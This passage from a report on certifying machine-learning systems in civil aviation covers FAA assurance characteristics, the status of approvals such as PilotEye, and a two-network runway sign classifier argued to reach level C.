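The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. An authority can examine and approve one version of a learned system, and any retrained version needs its own assurance. A learning system might differ from one aircraft to the next after a few weeks, so the authority would have to approve the way it learns. The FAA thought this might require new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification, and expected the subject to remain in research for more than three years.

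If engine wear made one aircraft burn 3% more fuel than others of its type, a learning version of the cruise-level adviser could adjust itself to that aircraft. With a learned version, whose network is frozen, Collins would have to collect flight records, retrain the network on the ground and provide evidence for the new version before releasing it. Ford stresses that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test.

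### The six characteristics the FAA asks about

In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should write requirements for. The table applies them to the cruise-level adviser, with invented figures and the older algorithm's answers taken as correct.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible requirement for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The altitude is within 300 feet of the algorithm's in 99% of those cases |
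| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The adviser works for weights of 50 to 80 tonnes and gives no suggestion at 90 tonnes |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | The average error on new flights is below 150 feet |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | With 95% confidence, at most 1 suggestion in 1,000 is wrong by more than 1,000 feet |
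| Sensitivity | The change in output when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the altitude by at most 300 feet |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data | The data cover every combination of weight, temperature and wind in the ODD |

Most of these are easy to measure if engineers can still run the older algorithm. Meeting the confidence requirement in the table would take about 3,000 independent comparisons with no error above 1,000 feet. A limit of one in a million would take about three million comparisons. If the algorithm needs one second for each answer, 100 processors could produce three million answers in less than nine hours. The comparisons still have to represent real flights, but so do the images for a runway detector, which people also have to label by hand.

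Engineers can use the physics of flight to check how strongly the network responds to a change in weight. A 1% change should move the best altitude by about 200 feet, so a network that moved it by 2,000 feet would be wrong even if its average error was small. Engineers would have to apply this check before the adviser rounds its answer to a flight level, because rounding can turn a small difference into a large one. Aircraft flying in the same direction often use levels 2,000 feet apart, such as 35,000 and 37,000 feet. If the best altitude is 35,900 feet, an error of 200 feet is enough to change the suggestion from 35,000 to 37,000 feet. Flying at the higher level would burn hardly any extra fuel, because the two levels are almost equally good in this case. A requirement stated in extra fuel burned would therefore reflect the harm better than one stated in feet.

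The definition of unintended behaviour leaves a gap because it covers only outputs for inputs outside the ODD. In conventional software, unintended behaviour also includes anything the program does in normal conditions that nobody asked for. If the network suggested 20,000 feet for one narrow range of weights in the middle of the ODD, this would count as an error under the FAA's list, and an average over many flights could hide it.

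Formal verification might rule out such a range if the network is small and has few inputs. Collins used it on the bearing estimator in ForMuLA, but the evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues list for the cruise-level adviser consists of test results.

### The public record of approvals

There appears to be no public record of a civil authority approving an airborne machine-learning function by December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun alerting as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection.

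| Function | Applicant or developer | Level | Public status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Cruise Level | Collins Aerospace | D | Means of compliance agreed with the FAA; no record of an approved product |
| PilotEye, traffic detection for aeroplanes | Avidyne, with Daedalean | C (planned) | Application made in December 2021; no record of approval |
| Ailumina Vista, traffic detection for helicopters | Daedalean | C (planned) | Audits under way in 2025; no record of approval |
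| Runway-overrun alerting for the E2 airliner | Embraer | Not stated | EASA approval announced in July 2026; no mention of machine learning |

PilotEye came closest to certification. It uses cameras to find other aircraft, including gliders and drones that do not transmit their position. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, and EASA was to validate it at the same time. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported in June that the two authorities had completed two of four planned audits and that certification should follow by the end of the year. In October, AOPA, the American pilots' association, reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

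The defence company Destinus then bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. In its announcement, Destinus (2026) describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" but names no certificate. It promises to continue the civil work, although Daedalean's former chief executive now oversees military programmes.

Two reports on Embraer's system do not imply that it uses a neural network, though it belongs to the category that Dubois named and could easily be mistaken for EASA's first AI approval. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms", and Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system "energy-based". An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 70² / (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres to stop, and ordinary software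 can compare this distance with the remaining runway.

The record may be incomplete, because an authority might have approved a minor function without announcing that it contained machine learning. But a company with the first approved product would have good commercial reasons to publicise it. In September 2026, AVweb was still reporting on demonstrations of cockpit AI in Cologne.

### Reaching level C with two networks

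*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) goes further than the approvals by extending the level D argument to level C, for a system that reads airport signs from a camera. If the system only informs the pilot, it needs level D. If it warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance, it needs level C. A version that supports fully autonomous taxiing would need level B or A.

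In the level C version, two networks examine each image. One person trained a YOLOv2 network in MATLAB on images from the flight simulator FlightGear, and another person trained a Faster R-CNN network in Python on images from the simulator X-Plane. Each network draws a box around the sign and names its type. A conventional monitor passes on the result only if both networks name the same type and their boxes overlap enough.

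The measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset horizontally by 5 pixels, they share 50 pixels and cover 150, which gives 0.33. This just passes the researchers' threshold of 0.32. They chose that value to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not calculate how many wrong results it would let through.

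Since both networks would have to fail together, the researchers argue that each can be at level D while the whole system meets level C. They examined the 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network model instead of the installed code. The other five include traceability and statement coverage, which trained networks cannot meaningfully meet. The researchers argue that these five matter less when there are two networks and a monitor.

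That argument depends on the networks making different mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues used different simulators, programming languages and developers, but they wrote one list of data requirements for both networks. The list covers dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk but not night, so both networks might misread the same floodlit sign. They measured how closely the boxes agreed, but did not report how often both networks were wrong in the same way.

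The data is also limited for a level C claim. One dataset traced to its requirements contains 552 simulated images, 48 of them in snow. Even if a network made no errors on 552 independent test images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate would be about 0.5%.

Durand and colleagues instead compared Xwing's runway detector with a numerical target for level C, which it missed. An applicant would need to both document compliance and meet such a target, since complete documentation does not make a network accurate enough. The compliance analysis for the sign classifier is the researchers' own, and an authority might not accept it.

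### A path to levels A and B, or a different problem

The FAA hopes to move from low levels to high ones as experience grows. In 2024 it thought internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible within three to five years. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* similarly call for regulators to start with low-risk uses, and argue that a function should face the same safety requirements whether or not it uses machine learning.

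Much of the work at levels C and D would carry over. Applicants learn to describe an ODD, keep records of their data and show that an installed network behaves like the trained one, and authorities learn what to ask for. Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years, told Evans's panel that fly-by-wire controls and GPS navigation also faced uncertainty until somebody certified the first version.

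The comparison with fly-by-wire has a weakness. Engineers wrote conventional flight-control software from requirements and could trace it back to them, so a higher level required more of the same kind of evidence. For neural networks, level D leaves out the hardest objectives, and the sign classifier's architecture avoids them at level C. Success at those levels is therefore little evidence that anyone can meet the objectives at A or B.

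Using two networks also helps less at higher levels. Two level D networks would not be enough for a hazardous failure condition, which would require either both networks to reach level C or one to reach level B. *DEM* (2024), which proposes a way to check individual outputs of a network, notes that earlier work had discussed certification at levels D and C, but that no network had reached level A.

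Service experience does not close the gap either, because levels A and B would require too many flight hours. Pilots who ignore a poor altitude suggestion may also never report it, so a clean service record could be partly due to missing reports.

Part of the disagreement comes from equating criticality with the difficulty of checking a network. The FAA's roadmap names three types of application to study: networks that replace a slow mathematical solution, recognise features of an image, or perceive the aircraft's surroundings. Engineers can check a network that replaces a calculation against the original at any level of criticality, but perception has no original to check against, even at level D.

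If the autopilot flew the suggested altitude without asking the pilot, the cruise-level adviser would need a higher assurance level. Engineers could still compare it with the older algorithm on as many inputs as they liked, and a conventional check could reject any altitude above the aircraft's limit, so approval at level D would be a real step towards that higher level. An autonomous version of the sign classifier would have no older algorithm to serve as a reference. If both networks misread the same holding sign, the monitor would pass the error on and the aircraft could taxi onto an active runway.
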